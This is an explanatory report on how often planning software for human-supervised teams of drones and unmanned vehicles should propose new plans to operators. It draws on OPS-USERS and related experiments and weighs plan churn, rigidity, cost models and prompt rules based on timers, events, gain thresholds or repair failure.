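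They also suggest that constant reassignment may lead operators to make more errors, though they don't test this. Frequent reassignment may matter less in OPS-USERS than elsewhere, since the operator approves a list of tasks and doesn't need to remember which vehicle is doing each one.

### Ways to damp the changes

Replanning less often reduces churn but delays the response to real changes in the situation. Designers can instead change the planning software so that it ignores small or doubtful improvements and still reacts to large ones.

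One way to limit wasted work is to require a minimum gain before a new plan can replace the old one. The OPS-USERS prompt threshold of 5% or 10% works this way, but it doesn't cover replans that operators start themselves, so an operator who opens the Schedule Comparison Tool without a prompt could accept a plan that is barely better.

A low threshold may also let through gains that come from the planner's imperfections. Bertuccelli and colleagues report that the auction method came within about 7% of the best possible score in tests. If the ground station's planner falls short by a similar amount, a new plan could exceed a 5% threshold just because the previous plan was unusually poor.

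A switching penalty applies to each change separately, while a threshold applies to the whole plan. Suppose the current plan scores 400 points and a proposed plan scores 445. Sending one aircraft to a newly found hostile target adds 43 points, and swapping the tasks of two other aircraft adds 2. The proposal is 11% better, so a 10% threshold accepts all of it, including the nearly worthless swap. If the planner instead deducts 5 points for every vehicle whose task changes, the swap lowers the score by a net 8 points, so the planner drops it and keeps the useful change. The original OPS-USERS formula includes a related penalty for time lost in switching between vehicles.

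Filtering deals with the noisy estimates themselves. Southern says that actively filtering the data can eliminate churn, and cites a 2004 paper by Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How on building a filter into the assignment algorithm. A simple filter averages each new measurement with the earlier ones:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × measurement.

If the measurement errors are independent, the filter shrinks them to about a third of their original size. But when the target really changes, the estimate needs 11 measurements to reflect 90% of the change, which takes nearly two minutes at one measurement every 10 seconds. A filter therefore suits a fluctuating sensor reading much better than a message from headquarters that a target is hostile. The planner should use that kind of message at once.

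A designer can also freeze the near-term part of the plan, so that a replan can change only later tasks. If the aircraft in the example has to finish any trip it has started, it reaches its first task after 100 seconds however often the system replans. Factory planners, who call repeated changes to a production schedule "nervousness", also freeze the first part of the schedule. But a hostile target may appear right beside an aircraft that isn't allowed to stop for it. A frozen schedule therefore needs exceptions, and if there are many, the churn returns.

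Partial replanning limits changes to certain places or vehicles. If a boat finds a target near the shore, the planner might reconsider the tasks of only the two nearest vehicles and let the other two continue their trips. This takes less computation than replanning for the whole team, but it can miss a better arrangement that involves every vehicle. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (Calvo and Capitán, 2024) describes a similar planner by Neville and colleagues, which repairs only the parts of the task plan that must change after an unexpected event.

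### Repairing a plan or making a new one

Calvo and Capitán also measured how much a planner can lose by starting again. Their software schedules a team of drones that inspect a solar power plant, watch over workers and deliver tools. The drones fly for up to 20 minutes and then recharge for 5. Some tasks need several drones at once, so a drone that arrives early has to wait for the others.

When a drone falls behind, the software first tries to repair the plan. Every drone keeps its tasks, and the late one makes up time by cutting its planned waits. Any remaining delay passes to the drones that have to work with the late one. The repair fails if a drone would then run out of battery. Full replanning reassigns all remaining tasks without using the old schedule, although drones normally finish tasks they have already started.

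The researchers generated 200 random missions, each with 50 tasks and 10 drones. They tested each mission once with a short delay (30 seconds to 2 minutes) and once with a long delay (10 to 20 minutes), for 400 trials in all. They compared repair, full replanning, and a combined method that replans only when repair fails. Their penalty score includes the mission's finish time, the time drones spend waiting, and how far team sizes differ from those requested.

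| Result | Repair | Full replanning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a valid plan, short delays | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Found a valid plan, long delays | 23% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Average rise in cost, short delays | 3.5% | 65.4% | 11.7% |
| Average rise in cost, long delays | 30.8% | 83.7% | 53.2% |
| Average rise in finish time, short delays | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Average rise in finish time, long delays | 1.8% | 4.3% | 3.7% |

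Each method's average covers only the trials in which it found a valid plan, so the average for repair leaves out the cases it couldn't handle. The combined method's results allow a fairer comparison. With short delays, it repaired 89.5% of the plans, raising their cost by an average of 3.5%, and replanned the other 10.5%. Its overall average increase was 11.7%, so the replanned plans must have cost about 82% more. Excluding those plans from the average for full replanning leaves an increase of about 63%, compared with 3.5% for repair on the same delays. The same calculation for long delays gives 91% for full replanning and 31% for repair.

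Most of this large increase is waiting time, and the missions finished only slightly later, even after full replanning. In the trials where both methods worked, the choice between them mattered little for a commander who mainly wants the work done by a certain time. It would matter more if waiting used fuel or left a target unwatched.

The loss also comes from using a fast planner that can miss the best plan, not from replanning itself. A full replan could choose the repaired plan, so a planner that always found the best plan would never do worse than repair. But finding the best plan takes too long. With only two tasks and three drones, an exact method took about 24 minutes on average, while the fast method took about 0.02 seconds. One safeguard that takes little computation would be to repair the old plan, make a new one, and keep whichever scores better. The prompt threshold in OPS-USERS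 should prevent some of this loss in a similar way.

Calvo and Capitán suggest that repair also suits operators, who typically prefer adjusting waiting times to reassigning drones, because reassignment means new flight plans and more complicated safety checks. The trials had no human operators, though, and each had just one delay and one response. The results therefore show how much harm a single careless replan can do, but not how the harm adds up when a system replans every 30 seconds.

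### The cost of keeping an old plan

A system that never changes its plan has no churn but has the opposite problem, rigidity, which means keeping an outdated plan. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how replanning more often reduces rigidity but increases churn.

Suppose the team replans every *T* seconds and each replan costs *c* points, including the operator's attention and any wasted travel. The cost of replanning is then *c*/*T* per second. New tasks arrive at a rate of *r* per second, and each one waits for the next replan. Since a task can arrive at any point in the interval, it waits *T*/2 seconds on average. If every second of waiting costs *w* points, the waiting costs *rwT*/2 per second. Together,

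cost per second = *c*/*T* + *rwT*/2.

The first part falls as *T* grows and the second part rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*c* / (*rw*)).

If each replan lowers the score by 20 points, a new task arrives once a minute, and each task loses half a point for every second it waits, the best interval between replans is √4,800, or about 69 seconds.

| Interval | Cost of replanning | Cost of waiting | Total per second | Compared with the best |
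|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 37% higher |
| 45 seconds | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 9% higher |
| 69 seconds | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.58 | – |
| 120 seconds | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 15% higher |

The total penalty changes slowly near the best interval, so a designer doesn't have to find it exactly. Misjudging the individual penalties is more serious. If each replan loses 5 points instead of 20, the best interval drops to about 35 seconds. Of the three intervals in the experiments, 30 seconds then has the lowest total penalty and 120 seconds by far the highest. The best interval also drops to 35 seconds if a replan still loses 20 points but waiting loses 2 points per second, as it might when most new tasks involve moving hostile targets.

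The model treats *c* as a fixed number, but churn depends on the replanning interval. In the two-task example, a reversal after 45 seconds wastes more flying than one after 30, but once the interval is longer than the trip, a replan wastes nothing. A real cost curve could therefore drop sharply at about the length of a typical trip, which the model's smooth curve would not show.

Operators also don't always wait for a prompt to replan. Southern notes that they have reason to replan on their own when they find a target, relabel one as hostile or create a search task. If they replan immediately for three-quarters of new tasks, only a quarter of the tasks wait for the next prompt, and the best prompt interval doubles to about 139 seconds. Long intervals between prompts may therefore do little harm if operators notice the important events themselves.

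### Simulated missions with slow communications

Southern's OPS-USERS missions provide some evidence on outdated information. Having people fly thousands of missions would have been impractical, so he wrote a program to act as the operator. The program identified targets, approved weapons fire and reviewed schedules about as quickly as human participants had, and it edited about a third of the schedules it reviewed.

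He varied the prompt interval from 30 to 120 seconds and the delay on every message between two vehicles, or between a vehicle and the ground station, from 0 to 10 seconds. He also tested three networks, in which the vehicles and the ground station could all communicate directly, formed two groups that communicated through the ground station, or passed messages one way around a ring. He ran 30 ten-minute missions for each combination, for a total of 3,780.

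| Measure | Effect of 120-second prompts compared with 30-second prompts | Effect of a 10-second delay compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 6.4 points higher | 4.3 points lower |
| Targets found | 4.4 points higher | 3.0 points lower |
| Time targets tracked | 3.1 points lower | about 7.5 points lower |
| Hostile targets destroyed | no significant difference | 15 to 17 points lower |

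(All figures are percentage points, averaged over the other conditions.)

Old information hurt some parts of the mission far more than others. Area covered and targets found fell slightly with a short delay and then leveled off, while tracking and the destruction of hostile targets kept getting worse as the delay grew. Before a strike, the ground station has to receive word of the target, the vehicles have to receive the approved plan, and they then have to hold an auction to decide which of them will attack. A delay slows every one of these steps. In the ring network, where a message could take up to 40 seconds to get around, the longest delay lowered tracking by about 15%, compared with about 4% in the other two networks.

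A message delay also slows the vehicles' negotiations with each other, so its effect differs from that of a late replan. The effect of the prompt interval is more direct evidence of rigidity. Each return visit to a target needs approval in a new schedule, so a long gap between replans can leave too little time to return before the system loses the target. Yet quadrupling the interval lowered tracking by only 3 points, perhaps because some events led to replans without a prompt.

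Southern wanted to know whether more frequent replanning could make up for slow communications, and found no evidence that it could. The effect of the prompt interval didn't depend significantly on the delay (p = 0.404) or on the network (p = 0.564). The cost model gives one possible reason. If every new task waits an extra *d* seconds for messages to arrive, the cost becomes

cost per second = *c*/*T* + *rwT*/2 + *rwd*.

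The last part is the same at every interval, so the delay makes the mission worse without changing the best time to replan.

### Another reason for poor searching at short intervals

The simulated missions also covered less ground at short prompt intervals. Area covered rose by about 6 points as the interval increased from 30 to 75 seconds, then stayed level. Southern's explanation is that frequent replans give vehicles new tasks as soon as they finish old ones, while with fewer replans they are free more often and spend that time searching. This explanation doesn't require an overloaded operator or churn.

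If this is right, part of the loss at short replanning intervals in the human experiments may have come from the vehicles doing more assigned work and less searching.

But some of the difference between the 30-second interval and the longer ones could come from a workload effect built into the program that played the operator. Southern had the program act correctly on only 40% of the messages about changed targets at the 30-second interval, compared with 70% at longer intervals, to match the mistakes that people had made in the fixed-interval experiment. When the program misses a message that a target is friendly, the vehicles keep tracking that target needlessly, which takes time away from the search.

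According to his summary of that experiment, people performed worse with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 45 or 120 seconds, which suggests that the harm comes mainly from very short intervals.

The simulated tracking results are harder to reconcile with those from people. Tracking was best with frequent prompts in the simulated missions, but in the dial experiment it was worst when the dial started at 30 seconds. Southern checked that his program matched human operators on area covered, targets found and hostile targets destroyed, but he reports no such check for tracking. The simulated trend may be wrong for people, or people may lose tracking time at short intervals for a reason not included in the program, such as losing their place on the map after a review.

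### Is there churn in OPS-USERS?

The vehicles in the fixed-interval experiment could cross the map in a couple of minutes, so many trips would have lasted longer than 30 or 45 seconds but less than 120, as in the example of the two tasks. A replan could therefore turn vehicles back before they arrived.

It is less clear why the planner would have reversed its choices. Southern switched off sensor noise in his missions, which removes the main cause that he and Bertuccelli and colleagues identify. Plans could still change because targets moved, because the operator edited a schedule or because two plans had nearly equal scores. Some of these changes would have been worth making. Abandoning a search to follow a newly found hostile target wastes part of an aircraft's trip, but it is probably the right choice.

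Two results count against churn as a major cause of the lower scores. In Southern's missions, the same planner prompted both the program and human operators, so frequent prompts should have produced any churn the planner itself causes. Yet tracking was best at 30 seconds, and the number of hostile targets destroyed didn't differ significantly. In the dial experiment, people replanned about equally often whichever interval they started with. Churn could explain their lower scores when they started at 30 seconds only if the replans came at worse times or changed more of the plan.

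A vehicle that flies back and forth over the same stretch also covers little new ground, so churn should lower the area covered. In the dial experiment, area covered was the only mission measure that didn't differ. It fell at short intervals in Southern's missions, but the extra assigned tasks could explain that drop equally well.

None of the OPS-USERS experiments reports a direct measure of churn, so none of this rules it out. Southern defines churn in his introduction but uses only the usual four mission measures, and Clare's computer model has no separate part for plan stability. Researchers saw assignments change repeatedly in the outdoor flights, but nearly all the trials succeeded. The idea that unstable plans lower the score in OPS-USERS remains a hypothesis.

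Testing it would not be difficult if the recordings include each vehicle's position and current task. Researchers could calculate

share of wasted travel = distance flown toward tasks later abandoned / total distance flown.

They would have to leave out trips that a vehicle abandoned for a good reason, such as a new hostile target or a change of orders. They should also separate the changes that followed a replan from the swaps that vehicles made among themselves, since a longer prompt interval wouldn't prevent the swaps. If the wasted share is about the same at 30 and 120 seconds, churn can't explain the difference in scores. If it is much higher at 30 seconds, replaying those missions with a penalty for switching and the same operator inputs would show how much of the loss the penalty recovers.

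## How should a system decide when to propose a new plan?

A planner that finds a better schedule every few seconds needs a rule for when to show one to the operator. Too many prompts take up the operator's attention and may cause repeated plan changes, while too few leave the vehicles on an outdated plan. The system can prompt at a fixed interval, after certain events, when the predicted gain is large enough, at an interval the operator sets, or only when the vehicles can't repair the plan themselves.

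### One mission under five rules

An invented ten-minute mission shows how much the number of prompts depends on the rule. "Gain" is how much better the planner rates its new schedule than the one the vehicles are following.

| Time | What happens | Gain | Can the vehicles cope by themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | The boat finds a target | 12% | No, tracking it is a new task |
| 2:20 | An aircraft loses its radio link for 4 seconds | under 1% | Yes |
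| 3:30 | The boat falls behind schedule | 3% | Yes |
| 5:10 | An aircraft breaks down | 9% | Yes, the others can cover its tasks |
| 6:30 | An aircraft finds a second target | 15% | No |
| 6:40 | Headquarters orders a new search | 6% | No |
| 8:30 | A tracked target has gradually moved off its expected course | 7% | Yes, by returning to it sooner |

At all other times, the planner has a schedule that is less than 1% better than the current one, so there is always a new plan to propose when the timer goes off. The operator accepts every proposal immediately. In the operator-set case, the interval is 45 seconds for the first three minutes and 120 seconds after that.

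| Rule | Prompts | Prompts with a gain of 5% or more | Wait after the second target appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval of 45 seconds | 13 | 4 | 15 seconds |
| New target, lost vehicle or new orders | 4 | 4 | none |
| Predicted gain of at least 5% | 5 | 5 | none |
| Interval set by the operator | 7 | 3 | 30 seconds |
| Vehicles cannot repair the plan | 3 | 3 | none |

Whether an event rule or a timer prompts the operator more often depends on how many events occur during the mission. If the team found 20 targets and received five new orders in ten minutes, the event rule would produce 25 prompts, while a timer set to 30 seconds would produce 20.

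### Prompts at set times

With a fixed interval, the system holds back better schedules and shows the newest one when the interval ends. This limits how much the operator has to review, since a 45-second interval allows at most 13 prompts in ten minutes, however many changes occur. It also combines changes that happen close together. In the log, one prompt at 6:45 covers both the second target and the new search. The event, threshold and repair rules produce two prompts for the same changes, ten seconds apart, and the second may arrive while the operator is still reviewing the first schedule.

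The timer's weakness is that it issues prompts regardless of what is happening in the mission. Nine of the 13 prompts offer a gain of less than 5%, and a vehicle that breaks down just after a prompt has to wait for the next one. Researchers have tested fixed intervals from 30 seconds to 30 minutes with OPS-USERS operators. Performance was worse at the 30-second interval in the original experiment, but not in Clare's later comparison with 45 seconds.

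An interval set by the operator works the same way, except that the operator can match it to their own pace. In the log, the operator chooses a longer interval during a quiet spell. This avoids six prompts, but the system then doesn't propose a new plan until 110 seconds after the breakdown at 5:10. The operator would have to shorten the interval again just as the mission gets busy. The dial experiment tested this rule with human operators.

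### Prompts after an event

An event rule is less rigid than a timer because it prompts the operator as soon as one of a list of important events happens.

Calvo, Silano and Capitán (2022), in *Mission Planning and Execution in Heterogeneous Teams of Aerial Robots*, describe an event-triggered system for power-line inspection. Its drones inspect towers, watch over workers and deliver tools. A planner at the ground station assigns the tasks, and software on each drone carries them out. The planner makes a new plan when:

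- a drone finishes a task;
- the crew requests a new task or changes the details of an earlier one;
- a drone loses contact or reconnects;
- a battery fault leaves a drone unable to finish its plan.

A new plan doesn't have to change every drone's work. The planner scores possible assignments on how well each drone suits its task and how far it must fly, with a penalty for interrupting a task in progress, and looks for the best score. When a drone fails, its own software clears its task list, sends it to the recharging station and reports the failure. The planner then divides the unfinished tasks among the other drones.

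A watchdog timer prevents replans after brief disconnections. It restarts whenever a message arrives, and the system treats a vehicle as lost only if the timer passes a set limit. With a limit of 10 seconds (an invented figure), the 4-second loss of contact in the log triggers no replan. Without the timer, that loss would trigger two, one when the link drops and one when it returns, and the event rule would produce six prompts instead of four. However, the system also waits 10 seconds before responding to a vehicle that really is lost.

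Calvo and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, with typed commands in place of the crew's hand gestures, and they describe no step in which a person approves a new plan. Adding an approval step would require a shorter list of triggers. If the vehicles in the log finished eight tasks, prompting the operator after each one would raise the number of prompts from four to 12.

Event rules can also miss gradual changes, such as the target in the log that moves off course. They don't limit how many prompts arrive at once either, and Mitchell and colleagues saw operators become overwhelmed when events came in bursts.

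There is some evidence from human operators that a system should prompt the operator as soon as a vehicle is lost. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025), people supervised six simulated drones on search-and-rescue missions. Those who took longer to deal with a stuck drone typically found fewer targets, though they may also have been slower at everything else.

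### Prompts when the gain is large enough

A threshold rule prompts the operator only when the planner predicts a large enough gain. This spares the operator from reviewing nearly identical schedules, and it can pick up gradual changes that aren't on a list of events. In the log, raising the threshold from 5% to 10% would leave only the two prompts about new targets, unless smaller gains add up in the meantime.

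The rule can't detect improvements that the planner's formula leaves out, so a schedule that is better for the commander may produce no prompt. The objective-function experiment used a 5% threshold with human operators but didn't compare it with other thresholds, so it doesn't show whether 5% was a good choice.

The operator's attention may also add little even when a new plan would bring a large gain, because the vehicles might achieve most of that gain without help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested alerts that take this into account. Twenty people supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while also checking the objects it had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from a simple rule and one with alerts from a learned policy.

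The simple rule sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4 centimeters in 12 seconds or explored no new ground for 10 seconds. The learned policy, trained on simulated missions, estimated whether an alert would be worthwhile. It mostly sent alerts when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone, and more often when human help was likely to work.

| | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned policy |
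|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy led to significantly more exploration and lower workload than either alternative. Fewer prompts don't always mean less work. People rated their workload highest when they had no alerts, and some said that alerts saved them from constantly watching the robot.

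The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from having fewer alerts or from better timing. Sending about 11 alerts per session at random moments would help separate the two. The experiment also involved one robot, and the operator was alerted to help with navigation, which is different from reviewing a schedule for a whole team.

Barr and colleagues' software for a team of drones combined a timer, events and a threshold. It ranked possible actions at a preset interval and whenever a new alert arrived. It showed the operator the top three, leaving out any action it predicted would do harm. Operators found 20% more targets with this advice than without it (p = 0.04, one-sided), and their workload ratings didn't differ significantly. The study compared advice with no advice, so it can't show which interval worked best or whether the ranking needed to change after every alert.

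Some of the drones' own alerts also expired. If a drone was unsure about a sighting, it kept scanning nearby while the operator had a chance to look, and dismissed the sighting if it found no better evidence. A replan prompt could similarly expire when the predicted gain disappears, so that the operator doesn't open a prompt that is no longer useful.

### Prompts when the vehicles cannot repair the plan

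The repair rule avoids the most prompts in the log, because it involves the operator only when the vehicles have no valid way to continue or need approval for a new task. OPS-USERS vehicles already swap approved tasks among themselves, which Clare and colleagues note is faster than waiting for the operator. But the planner can still prompt the operator about a better schedule when the vehicles could have continued without one.

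In Calvo and Capitán's later simulations, repair failed after about one in ten short delays and about three in four long ones. The rule would therefore avoid many reviews when problems are small but few when they are serious.

A valid repair may still be a poor plan. In the log, the remaining vehicles can cover the broken aircraft's tasks, so for 80 seconds the system doesn't tell the operator about a schedule that is 9% better. A designer could add a gain threshold to the repair rule, so that the system prompts the operator when the best new plan is better than the repair by more than a set amount.

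Some operators adopt a version of this rule on their own. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones during seven-minute building inspections. One pilot rearranged routes to finish small buildings first when there were few drones, but concentrated on keeping the drones safe when there were more. In an earlier trial, another pilot suggested that the system report only complex errors.

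The pilots also knew less about the drones as the fleet grew. Their average score on questions about the drones' status fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.61 with 15, where 1 is perfect. An operator who hears only about failures may also know less about the vehicles and need longer to understand the situation when a prompt arrives. Xu and colleagues didn't compare alert rules, and larger fleets also had more navigation errors, so this risk still needs testing.

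The software can also switch to a prepared fallback when repair fails. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that keep a chosen tactic in place for a minimum time and force a fallback when no permitted tactic remains. The minimum time limits how often the tactic changes, and the fallback gives the operator time to respond. The results come from simulated aircraft. In one comparison, a later version of the learned controller succeeded in 70% of missions, up from 56%, but the share of missions with a collision rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. The rules checked which tactics were allowed but didn't guarantee a safe distance between aircraft, so a plan that passed these checks could still lead to a collision.

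### Combining and withholding prompts

Any of these rules can produce prompts at awkward moments. A short waiting period would help when triggers come in bursts. If the system waited 15 seconds after each trigger for another one, the second target and the new search would share one prompt. The repair rule would then produce two prompts instead of three, but each would arrive 15 seconds later. An urgent hostile target should probably trigger a prompt immediately.

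The system could also withhold a prompt if the operator has already noticed the change. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, used an eye tracker to do this with 25 students, most with military training. The students directed three simulated uncrewed aircraft and protected a convoy. The display added a message, a change of color or a flashing box only if a student didn't look at an important change within 3 seconds.

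Scores were higher with the cues overall (p = 0.013), but only for people who completed the session without cues first. A real benefit from the cues, combined with practice, could explain this pattern. If practice and the cues each raised scores by the same amount, the two benefits would add up for people who had the cues second and cancel out for people who had them first. But 88% of participants said they hadn't noticed the cues, and the cues didn't significantly speed up the first decision after an interruption, so it is unclear how they helped.

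OPS-USERS could use a simpler version without an eye tracker. The system could restart the prompt timer when an operator opens the Schedule Comparison Tool shortly before a scheduled prompt, since the operator has already seen the latest proposal. This would avoid some unnecessary prompts for the many people who replan at their own times. Neither Jei and colleagues nor Barr and colleagues tested the timing of schedule reviews, so the best waiting period is unknown.

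### Planners that use language models

Language models can reduce the number of plans that an operator has to write or check. In Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues' *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator describes a mission in one sentence, such as a request to check houses for fire. A language model chooses places on a map to inspect, and conventional software divides them among up to five drones. The operator can check the chosen places before launch and doesn't need to review a separate plan for each drone.

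After the flight, however, the operator has images to check. The system found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions, but it reported a median of 37 images per mission, and many didn't show the incident. At an illustrative 5 seconds per image, checking them would take about three minutes. The operator would be checking results instead of plans, and the total workload may not fall by much.

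Checking the plan before launch still matters. In an early version, one language model changed the scale of the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route, so the researchers moved that step into fixed software. In five of the 11 failed missions, the model chose no locations near the incident. An operator might have noticed an unvisited building on the map, but no human operators took part in the tests.

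The system also plans only once per mission, so it doesn't show how often a person should review changes during a flight. Planning, flight simulation and image analysis together took a median of 135 to 180 seconds, depending on the language model, compared with about 10 seconds for a new schedule in OPS-USERS. If planning accounts for much of the longer time, it would limit how often the system could prompt the operator.

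### What the MIT researchers recommend

Clare and colleagues stress the importance of finding an appropriate rate for prompts, because different starting intervals in the dial experiment changed both performance and how people replanned. The mission scores support this advice, although the average rate of replanning didn't detectably change.

Their preference for starting with a 45-second interval has weaker support. The scores are a good reason to avoid 30 seconds, but the 45-second and 120-second intervals differed clearly only in hostile targets destroyed.

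Clare and colleagues mainly recommend letting operators adjust the replanning frequency. They acknowledge that this didn't improve overall performance, but argue that it could help people avoid a dangerously high workload. The experiment can't confirm this because every group had a dial for changing the frequency. Clare and colleagues also say that operators, on average, lowered their workload after a 30- or 45-second starting interval and raised it after a 120-second one. The average dial settings moved in those directions, but the median final settings after the two shorter starts were still 30 and 45 seconds, and the researchers don't report a matching change in workload during the missions.

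As worded, the recommendation also goes slightly beyond the experiment. It would have designers control how often the automation generates plans for approval, but the dial controlled only how often the system notified operators about them. If a designer slowed the planner itself, an operator who replans early could have nothing new to review.

An adjustable interval is still a reasonable feature, since it takes little work to add and many people chose to use it. Clare and colleagues warn that deciding on a rate may take up operators' attention without their noticing, and they call for more research on the effect of letting operators choose. The system also still needs a good default, since operators never changed the interval in more than a third of the missions.
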